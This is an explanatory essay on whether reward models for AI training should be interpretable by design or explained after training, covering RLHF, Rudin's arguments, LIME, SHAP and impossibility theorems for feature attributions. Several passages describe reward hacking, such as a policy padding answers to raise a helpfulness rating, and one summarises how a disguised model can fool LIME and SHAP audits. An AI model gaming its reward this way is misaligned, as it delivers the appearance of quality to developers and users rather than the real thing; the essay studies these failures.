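# Should safety-critical reward models be interpretable by design or explained after training?

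## What is a reward model, and what would make one interpretable?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a single number for how good the response is. During training, developers adjust the AI system over many rounds so that its responses score higher. The reward model is usually a large neural network itself. Anyone can compare the scores it gives to two responses but cannot tell from them which properties of the text produced the difference, as He, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RewardExplainer*.

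Developers who want to understand a reward model's scores can either restrict the model's form from the start, so that people can follow how it produces them, or train an ordinary network and investigate it afterwards with separate tools. Researchers debated the same choice earlier for models that assess borrowers, patients and defendants.

Developers use reward models because many goals are easy to recognise but hard to specify. A program can check whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests, and developers train AI systems directly on such checks, but no comparable program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the technique to such hard-to-specify problems and to the hope that simple preference signals might be enough to solve them.

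### From comparisons to scores

Training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually takes three stages, described in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025). Developers first take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on example answers written by people. Good example answers are expensive, and no collection of them covers everything users will ask, so in the next stage the developers collect judgments about answers the model itself has produced.

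Records of these judgments make up the preference data. A typical record holds a prompt, two responses and a mark for the better one. The mark may come from a contractor following written instructions or from a judge, which here means a language model that decides which response is better. Either way, the record shows which response won but not why, as Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Constitutions to Control*. It can also be wrong. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), annotators work under time pressure and with ambiguous material, reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may favour a confident but wrong answer.

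To get from comparisons to scores, developers change the last step of a language model. A language model processes a text into a long list of numbers, its internal state, which it normally uses to predict the next word. For a reward model, Lambert explains, developers add a small linear layer on top, which multiplies each number in the final internal state by a learned weight. The sum of the results is the score.

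The remaining task is to find weights, in this layer and in the network beneath it, that make the scores agree with the recorded judgments. Most developers use a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison equals its share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, gives

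P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) = 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of the time. If the annotator chose A, the penalty for this example, called the loss, is −ln(0.73) = 0.31. If the annotator chose B, to which the model gave a probability of only 0.27, the loss is −ln(0.27) = 1.31. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over all the examples. This raises the scores of winning responses relative to losing ones, most strongly where the model had the order wrong. Developers commonly make just one pass through the data, because further passes risk overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples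 at the expense of new ones.

Only the gap between scores enters the formula. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would give the same 0.73, and one could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any predicted probability. A reward of 2.0 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt, unlike a 2% chance of default, which can be interpreted on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this kind of training as logistic regression on score differences, and cautions that the preference data do not determine what the scores should be for responses outside the range they cover. Two reward models could agree on every recorded comparison and still disagree about an unusual response.

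### From scores to a trained system

In the last stage, the developers train the AI system itself, which researchers call the policy. The policy generates a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make responses that scored above the policy's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Lambert says this process takes thousands or even millions of batches of prompts.

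Most developers also hold the policy close to where it began. They keep a frozen copy of it, the reference, and subtract a penalty that grows as the two drift apart. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for different responses have moved from the reference's, and β sets the price of moving. A high β keeps the policy near its starting point and limits how much reward it can gain. With a low β it can go further in whatever direction the scores point.

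Engineers call a component safety-critical when its failure can cause serious harm. Reward models can qualify because of their role in training, even though users never interact with them. If a credit model wrongly rejects an applicant, the harm falls on that applicant, and the lender can review the case. A reward model's errors, by contrast, pass into the policy's weights and affect every later output for every user, even after the reward model is no longer in use. If its scores slightly favour flattery, training will tend to produce an assistant that flatters, and there will be no single decision to appeal.

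Training a policy against a reward model is also a search for the reward model's weak points. Credit models face a similar problem on a smaller scale. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, which does nothing for their ability to repay. But a borrower can change only a few entries in a file, by hand, whereas a policy can vary every word of its response, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever variation scores well, regardless of the reason. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the result as pressure towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data. The preference data did not settle how those responses should be scored.

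*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example of what such a search can find. A robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the robot's reward gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen. The omission is harmless in one respect, because this reward never ranks a cleaning plan above one the owner values more. Now suppose the reward counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner values those plans at 1 and 2. Training that raises this reward can move the robot from the better plan to the worse one. Both rewards are incomplete, and it takes some working out to see that only the second reverses the owner's ranking. A learned reward over free text can't be checked this way,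 because nobody can list all the possible responses.

### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

An opaque model, or black box, is one whose computation is too complicated for people to follow, or one that its owner keeps secret. This definition comes from Rudin (2018), whose *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues against using such models where an interpretable one would do. Either condition can hold without the other. For example, anyone can download the weights of an openly published reward model, but the model is still opaque because people cannot tell what its billions of numbers do together.

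An inherently interpretable model is restricted in form so that people can follow how it reaches its output. Rudin holds that no single definition can serve every field, because the useful restriction differs between fields. A designer might allow only a few input variables, or require that the output never fall when a particular variable rises. These models range from fully transparent to only lightly constrained, so interpretability is a matter of degree.

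Lipton distinguished three kinds of transparency by what a person can understand about a model, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses them to sort models. Simulatability means that a person could take the inputs and work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency, as Lipton defines it, means that people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will arrive at a single solution. A linear model with ten thousand plainly named inputs may be decomposable, but no one could work through it in a reasonable time. Lipton concluded that linear models and decision trees are not interpretable merely because of their type, and that a large enough one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

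A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. In RewardExplainer, a recent example for reward models, He and colleagues train a second language model, the explainer, to compare two responses and list specific behaviours that might account for the higher score. To check a listed behaviour, they add it to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible, and then have the reward model score both rewrites. The behaviour passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. They then use these results to train the explainer further. The explanations describe how the reward model reacts to changes in a text, not the calculation inside it.

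Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For example, a reward model might give higher scores to responses with more words, and a developer might be told that it rewards thoroughness. Because thorough answers tend to be long, this explanation would predict most scores correctly and sound sensible to the developer. It would still be unfaithful, but the developer would discover this only when the model gave a high score to a long answer with no substance. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They also think that anyone who calls a model "inherently interpretable"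 has to test that claim by the same standard.

### A readable sum of unreadable terms

Someone who asks to see how a reward model works may want to know how the model combines its parts into a score, or how it computes each part. An answer to one question can leave the other untouched. Take a made-up reward model with a short formula:

reward = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × honesty

A neural network reads the response and rates each quality from 0 to 5. Suppose an answer gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for honesty, so its reward is 2.1 + 0.6 = 2.7. Someone then adds two paragraphs that repeat earlier content, and the network's helpfulness rating rises to 4, making the reward 2.8 + 0.6 = 3.4. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.7 means a 67% chance that the padded version is preferred to the original.

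A developer who inspects this model can see that the whole gain came from the helpfulness term, and that helpfulness has more than twice the weight of honesty. If that balance looks wrong, the developer can change it. But the developer cannot see why the helpfulness rating rose from 3 to 4. The network may have been responding to length, in which case the formula would still count the gain as helpfulness.

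Researchers have built reward models roughly like this. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe earlier designs that rate qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity separately, then add up the ratings with weights. They object that each rating is itself still opaque. Reward models that add up scores for written criteria, like the one Gaebler and colleagues propose, also depend on a language model to produce the scores, and its scoring errors carry over into the reward.

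Even an ordinary, opaque reward model ends in a weighted sum, because its last layer is linear. Anyone with access to the model can read the weights, but they are of little use because the terms they multiply are unnamed numbers from the network's internal state. Naming the terms is an improvement, but a name describes what the designers hoped a term would measure, which may not be what it measures in the trained network.

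A model can also have inputs that everybody understands but combine them in a way nobody can follow, like a deep network that takes in a borrower's age, income and number of late payments. Replacing that network with a short weighted sum would make the credit model fully readable, because the number of late payments is just a count from a file. A response written in ordinary language has few such ready-made quantities, so something has to rate its helpfulness from the text, and at present that is usually another neural network.

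Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while worsening or failing to improve what the designers wanted it to measure. For example, a policy might learn to pad its answers because padding raises the helpfulness rating.

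## What is the argument for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions?

The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who has built predictive models for courts, hospitals and electricity networks. Organisations that make high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, often adopt an opaque model and then add a second model to explain its outputs. Rudin thinks they should instead build a readable model from the start, and she gives five main reasons.

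### Rudin's five reasons

Rudin argues that simple and complicated models usually perform about equally well on structured data, meaning tables in which each column is informative on its own, such as age or number of prior arrests. For such data, she rejects as a myth the common assumption that a readable model must predict less well. She adds that comparisons on a fixed dataset ignore how analysts work. They look at the results, notice something odd, repair the data and train again, which is easier with a model they can read. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly.

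Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that good interpretable models exist. On a finite dataset, many models of quite different forms often come close to the best accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model simple enough to follow. This is not guaranteed, and the argument is less reassuring for text, where a single word means little on its own. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) accepts that neural networks currently have an advantage on such raw data, but argues that designers can make the networks more interpretable. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) also sides with Rudin and tests networks whose training incorporates rules written by people, though such rules can constrain a network's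 behaviour without making the rest of it readable.

Rudin's next reason is that explanations "must be wrong." An explanation that matched the original model completely would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original. Even an explanation that predicts the model's outputs well can misdescribe how it works. For example, a model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history alone. Both are correlated with race in the datasets Rudin has studied, so a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race. A defendant who received that rule as an explanation would be wrongly told that the decision was based on race.

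Explanations can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin's example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps showed which parts of the photograph influenced the output, but not why the network would assign one label rather than the other.

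The remaining two reasons concern the people who use a score. A judge may know that a crime was much worse than the formal charge suggests. If the risk score is opaque, the judge can't tell whether it already accounts for this, or how far to adjust it. Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. One recidivism tool can require more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A published formula with 130 inputs would have the same problem, so this is an objection to long forms rather than to opacity.

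These last two reasons carry over poorly to reward models. No one enters the response by hand, and the training algorithm uses each score without a judge first weighing it against other information. The case for interpretable reward models therefore has to rest mainly on accuracy, faithfulness and how much an explanation leaves out. Rudin also objects that a developer who adds an explanation model to an opaque one has two models to debug, and this objection does apply to reward models.

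### Putting a price on size

Rudin turns the preference for simple models into a training objective. Suppose the model is a list of if-then rules for predicting whether borrowers will default. The training program searches for the list f that minimises

(share of training examples that f misclassifies) + λ × size(f)

where size(f) is the number of rules and λ sets the price of each one. With λ = 0.01, a rule costs as much as one percentage point of training error. The program will add a rule only if the rule lowers the error by at least that much, so with 10,000 borrowers in the training data, an extra rule has to remove at least 100 mistakes.

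Suppose a list of three rules misclassifies 20% of the examples. Its total is 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23. A fourth rule would reduce the error to 19.5%, but the total would rise to 0.195 + 0.04 = 0.235, so the program keeps the shorter list. If the designer lowers λ from 0.01 to 0.001, the totals become 0.203 and 0.199, and the program chooses the longer list.

The formula's penalty on the number of rules can reduce accuracy on the training examples, but the shorter list may do just as well on new cases, because small gains in training often come from chance patterns. Rudin and colleagues later stated the position more carefully. They agree that restricting a model to very few terms almost always reduces accuracy, but deny that there is evidence of a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability, which in their view involves more than size. Their broader objective replaces the rule count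 with whatever penalty suits the field, and it can also include firm constraints.

Finding the best list is computationally hard because the number of possible lists is enormous. The counts of rules and mistakes also change in jumps, so the gradual weight adjustments that train neural networks don't work. Rudin reports that specialised algorithms can still solve some realistic problems exactly within minutes.

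A more basic difficulty for reward models is that the size penalty depends only on the number of terms, not on how hard each term is to understand. A reward that adds ratings for helpfulness and honesty would have a size of two, even if an opaque network supplied both ratings.

### Two proposals for regulators

Rudin doesn't expect companies to adopt interpretable models voluntarily. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but it would struggle to charge for a rule list that fits on an index card. The company also isn't harmed when a faulty score lengthens someone's time in prison.

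She therefore considers banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The ban would be hard to enforce because a company can't easily prove that no equally good interpretable model exists. The reporting requirement avoids this problem by making the company try interpretable methods and letting outsiders decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the opacity.

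Companies sometimes defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a published score. Rudin replies that if people can game a score, its designers probably measured the wrong thing. Improving a credit score, for example, should require becoming more creditworthy.

Rudin concedes that some high-stakes application might need an opaque model, although she had not come across one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. She also concedes that an overly broad ban could drive companies away from problems where machine learning would help. Rudin and colleagues exempt low-stakes uses such as advertising, and tasks where a person can check the result afterwards, such as outlining the chambers of the heart in a scan. They do not exempt self-driving cars, however reliable, because investigators would need to find the cause of a crash. Reward models only partly fit the exemption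 for checkable results, because developers can read a sample of the scored responses, but a training run produces far too many to read them all.

Both proposals also depend on comparing performance, which for a reward model could mean how often it agrees with people's recorded preferences or how good a policy developers get by training against it. Reward models that tie on the first measure can differ on the second.

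### Can an explanation be partial and true?

In her argument about faithfulness, Rudin treats an incomplete explanation as a wrong one. That holds for the kind of explanation she has in mind, a second model meant to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour. But people also use "explanation" for a statement about one decision. Suppose a bank tells an applicant, "We rejected you because you have four late payments." This leaves out most of the bank's model, but it is true if four late payments lead to rejection regardless of everything else in the file.

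Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, describes methods that find such statements by logical proof. Write κ(x) for the model's prediction on input x, and let v be the case that needs explaining. An abductive explanation is a set X of features for which

for every possible input x: if x_i = v_i for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

and from which nobody can remove a feature without losing this guarantee. *No silver bullet* (2023) works through a small decision tree for the game tic-tac-toe with five input features. For the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) the tree predicts class 1, and features 3 and 5 are enough to guarantee this. Any change to the other three leaves the prediction as it is. The explanation omits three of the five features and contains nothing false.

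So Rudin's premise does not rule out partial but true explanations, but it is much less clear whether anyone can produce them for the models that matter here. Marques-Silva reports no observable progress since 2019 in computing full explanations of this kind for complex neural networks. Researchers have turned to a weaker version, which guarantees the prediction only for inputs close to the original.

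Marques-Silva also calls the proposal to replace complex models with interpretable ones "largely discredited", which seems too strong. One criticism from this line of work is that people who read a decision tree by eye often give redundant reasons, because the path they follow includes features that made no difference. Such an explanation is longer than necessary but still true. *No silver bullet* itself recommends these models because software can efficiently compute exact explanations for them.

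Some philosophers defend explanations that contain falsehoods. Physicists, for example, treat gas molecules as points without volume, which is false but explains a good deal about gases. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues on similar grounds that scientific models have never had to be strictly true, and that the real task is to separate useful idealisations from deceptive explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world. But an interpretable credit model also makes the lending decisions, so if it oversimplifies the world, its mistakes lower its measured accuracy. An explanation of an opaque model doesn't make the decisions, so people may not notice when it oversimplifies that model.

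### What is 90% agreement worth?

Rudin argues that if an explanation model agrees with the original model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users who don't know which ones can trust neither the explanations nor the original model. In lecture slides from 2024, Marques-Silva similarly asks whether anyone would ride in a car that fails to brake 10% of the time.

An explanation doesn't have to be right every time if a developer is using it to look for faults, because the developer can check it. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest x-rays that had learned to rely on the word "portable", which appeared on some images because of the equipment used. She grants that either an interpretable model or an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed the fault.

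Imperfect explanations can also help with individual decisions. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on x-rays with an AI system. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the relevant parts of the image than when it gave only its prediction. The highlighting made them more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule incorrect ones. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that in other experiments explanations made people rely too heavily on the system, or made the human-AI team less accurate.

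The radiologists could compare each highlighted region with their own reading of the x-ray, but usually no expert checks a reward model's scores before they affect the policy in training. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Reward models resemble the autonomous algorithms in this respect.

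The 90% figure is also weaker evidence of a good explanation than it appears. Suppose an opaque model approves 900 of 1,000 loan applications. An "explanation" that predicts approval for everyone agrees with the model 90% of the time but explains none of the 100 rejections. The rule based on race could agree even more often and still be false. It matters where the disagreements fall and whether the user can recognise them. For a reward model, they may fall on the same responses that training makes common.

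### Is interpretability too vague to require?

Before Rudin's paper appeared, Lipton raised a different objection, that researchers used "interpretability" for several distinct properties, often without defining it, and still presented it as obviously desirable. He asked them to choose a definition and show that their model met it. Rudin and colleagues respond that nobody has found a single correct measure of performance either, so researchers choose among accuracy, precision, recall and many others according to the task. They argue that researchers can choose a measure of interpretability in the same way.

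This is a good answer for someone designing a model, who can ask the doctors or judges concerned what they need to understand. It is less convincing as support for a ban on opaque models. Once a court has settled on a performance measure, anyone with the data can recompute the result, but a ban would need someone to decide whether a particular model counts as interpretable, and vendors would favour whichever definition their own product met.

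Lipton also explains that people ask for interpretability when the quantity they can measure differs from what they care about. An employer, for instance, may want a hiring model to be ethical and lawful as well as accurate, but can directly optimise only accuracy. This problem is acute for reward models, because agreement with recorded preferences is only a substitute for good behaviour by the trained policy.

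A readable model can still mislead its readers about the world. In a linear model of flu risk, Lipton notes, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Oh and Jin (2026) argue more generally, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, that even when a model predicts accurately and an explanation faithfully describes how it works, this doesn't show that the world works the same way. They are writing about opaque models, but the point also applies to readable ones. A positive weight on citations would show that a reward model favours citations, but developers would need other evidence to tell whether citations make the answers better.

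### Should tested accuracy come first?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should value tested accuracy above explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also led to harmful treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model will miss illnesses that a better one would catch. He argues that regulators should instead approve each system only for tasks on which it has proved accurate, compare it with current practice in clinical trials and keep auditing it.

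London and Rudin disagree less than this suggests, because Rudin's ban applies only where an interpretable model performs equally well. It would not require a hospital to give up accuracy. They differ mainly over how far to trust the accuracy figures. Rudin and colleagues mention a reported performance figure for models that select IVF embryos, which was inflated by a sample full of obvious cases. The x-ray network that relied on the word "portable" could likewise do well in tests and fail at a hospital with different equipment. People who can read a model have a chance to notice such problems before the model fails.

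London's approach also works best when future cases resemble the tested ones. New patients usually resemble those in a drug's trial, and nobody is searching for patients in whom the drug will fail. Policy training, however, steers the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, so accuracy measured before training may not last. Developers who follow London's advice would have to keep testing the reward model on the policy's current responses, and test the policy's behaviour using measures other than its reward.

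## How far can explanations made after training be trusted?

Most of the evidence on post-hoc explanations concerns two methods, LIME and SHAP. Both explain one prediction at a time by giving each feature a number for its contribution, called a feature attribution. An analyst feeds the model altered versions of a case and records how the output changes, so neither method requires access to the model's internal workings.

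### How LIME and SHAP work

Suppose a credit model gives an applicant a 40% chance of default. LIME first creates many artificial applicants by adding random noise to the entries in the real applicant's file, and the model predicts a risk for each. LIME then fits a linear model to these predictions, giving more importance to the artificial applicants who most resemble the real one. The weights of this linear model are the explanation. In the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

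Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, x′ runs over the artificial cases, π(x′) is larger for cases nearer the real one, and Ω(g) counts the features with non-zero weights. The last term keeps the explanation short.

SHAP divides the difference between a model's prediction and an average prediction among the features, using a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. The rule requires predictions made without a given feature, but most models need every input, so SHAP substitutes values of that feature from other records and averages the resulting predictions.

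A hypothetical model has two features, A and B. It predicts a risk of 0.10 with neither feature, 0.20 with A alone, 0.14 with B alone and 0.40 with both. Adding A first raises the risk by 0.10, and adding A after B raises it by 0.26. The average of the two, 0.18, is A's Shapley value. B adds 0.04 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.12. The two values add up to 0.30, the difference between the predicted risk with both features and with neither.

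For d features, the value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of other features, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S keep the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Seven features have 128 subsets, but thirty have more than a billion, so analysts usually rely on an approximation called KernelSHAP.

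A theorem gives SHAP a stronger foundation than LIME has. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three requirements. The attributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature that contributes at least as much in one model as in another must get at least as large a value. But the theorem applies only once the analyst has decided how to fill in missing features, and that decision affects the results. The usual way is to draw the values from other records without checking that the combination is plausible, which can produce impossible cases such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment.

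Shapley values also don't show how features interact. In the example, A and B add 0.10 and 0.04 separately but 0.30 together, so more than half of the joint increase comes from their interaction. SHAP splits that part equally between them, so it would give the same explanation for a model in which A always adds 0.18 and B always adds 0.12. Removing B would lower the risk to 0.20 in the first model but only to 0.28 in the second. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proves that SHAP succeeds for every model in a class only if none of the models contains such interactions.

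### Models built to fool an explanation

LIME and SHAP query a model with artificial cases, which often look quite unlike real ones. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest vendor could exploit this difference to hide a model's discrimination from regulators who must be allowed to query it. The vendor adds a second model that does not discriminate and a detector that distinguishes real records from artificial ones. The discriminatory model then handles real people's records, and the second model handles the artificial cases.

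"Fooling LIME and SHAP" tested whether discriminatory models could be disguised from these two explanation methods, using records of 6,172 American defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The models used only race, or only gender for the loans. With one harmless feature as a decoy, LIME ranked the decoy as the most important feature for every defendant and community in the test data and for 91% of the loan applicants. The attack on SHAP succeeded for 84% of defendants, all communities and 85% of applicants. With two decoys, it succeeded for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities.

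The SHAP results are weaker than they look because the disguise partly changed the behaviour it was meant to hide. The disguised models built to fool SHAP made the same predictions as the discriminatory ones for only 91% of defendants, 80% of applicants and 75% of communities, while those built to fool LIME did so on all the real test records. Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

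Explanations made after training can mislead even developers who are explaining their own reward model and have no reason to deceive themselves. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example with two features whose values in the data all lie on a ring. The model's output on the ring depends on the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point there, because SHAP also averages over points off the ring, where the model's outputs cancel the effect. The researchers built this model deliberately, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary training produces one like it.

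### When explanations disagree

Analysts often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always did this and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The paper then compares LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an input.

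One study compared the 11 words that each explanation method ranked highest for a network that sorted news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of these words had the same rank in both lists. This is a strict measure, since one extra word at the top of a list moves all the others down. On images, agreement depended heavily on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

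Disagreement between explanations doesn't prove that any of them is false. Suppose a linear credit model adds two percentage points of risk for each late payment, and an applicant has exactly the average number of them. The gradient is 2 and the SHAP value is 0. Both are correct, because the gradient measures how much risk one more late payment would add, while the SHAP value measures how much this applicant's late payments raise the risk compared with the average. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) traces much of the trouble to the vague question of which features are "important", which different methods make precise in different ways.

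In practice people may not choose between methods on that basis. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and about another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, so developers would tend to miss the surprising faults they need to find. Of the fourteen participants who had met conflicting explanations at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict and only two suggested measuring which explanation fitted the model better.

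*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more. Analysts would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and still mislead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features carry overlapping information (are collinear). For example, if longer responses also contain more examples, one reward model might rely on length and another, equally accurate, on examples. A ranking faithful to both models would have to leave the two features unordered, so it would be incomplete.

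### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of methods, a feature's attribution does not guarantee how the score will change when the feature changes. For example, a positive value for income does not guarantee that a higher income would raise the score, though people often read it that way.

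The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular gradient method, have both properties.

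Suppose a user wants to know whether a score rises or falls as income increases slightly, and decides by looking at the attribution. Let specificity be the user's chance of being right about the rising model that is hardest to recognise, and sensitivity the chance of being right about the hardest falling one. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss gets 0.5 on both, so no way of reading the attribution comes with a better guarantee than a coin toss.

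The reason is easiest to see in a model with one feature, where the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction. If both are 0.20, the SHAP value is zero, whether the predicted risk is rising steeply, falling or flat at that point. The proof extends this to many features by keeping the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changing it elsewhere until the attribution reaches any chosen value.

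The theorem assumes that the feature can vary over a continuous range, with some baseline cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple bends elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. This is a worst-case result, so networks trained on real data might be better behaved.

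Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time and checked whether its attribution had correctly indicated which direction would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks but were also close to guessing on images.

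Attributions describe linear models exactly, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes. A user can also query the model directly instead of using attributions. In one example with ten features and a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of models that were sensitive to small changes, without false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works only for narrow questions. For reward models, a developer can rewrite a response and score it again, as in the RewardExplainer checks.

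Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the problem to other kinds of explanation. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other cases that the prediction alone does not. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative once the user knows a limit on depth. Gradients are informative only if the model's slope cannot change too abruptly. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because a sufficiently flexible model can match any finite number of them and still behave in any way on other cases.

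This gives Rudin's position some support, since explanations come with guarantees mainly when the model is already simple. But "simple" here means that the model's slope changes only gradually, and a network with millions of weights could meet that condition and still be unreadable. Developers might therefore make explanations more dependable by limiting how abruptly the slope can change, without making the model interpretable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) similarly finds that SHAP meets several stability conditions only under restrictive assumptions, including that the model is smooth. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tables and leave text to future work. For language models, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that post-hoc methods can succeed but aren't guaranteed to, because ordinary training optimises only for prediction.

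### Questions with dependable answers

Bordt and colleagues defend explanations that answer a definite question, comparing them to statistics such as an average, which is useful to someone who knows what it summarises. A counterfactual explanation, for example, identifies a change that would have led to a different prediction. An anchor is a rule that defines a group of similar cases, together with the share of them that get the same prediction. A lender's anchor might be that the model approves 99% of applicants with an income above $50,000 and no late payments.

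Günther and colleagues find that a counterfactual is informative about other cases if it is the smallest change that alters the prediction, because every smaller change leaves the prediction unchanged. Practical programs rarely guarantee this, since they search for a small change without proving that it is the smallest. An anchor, a rule stating conditions under which the model gives the same prediction, is informative for decision trees of any depth if it has no exceptions, but not if it holds 99% of the time.

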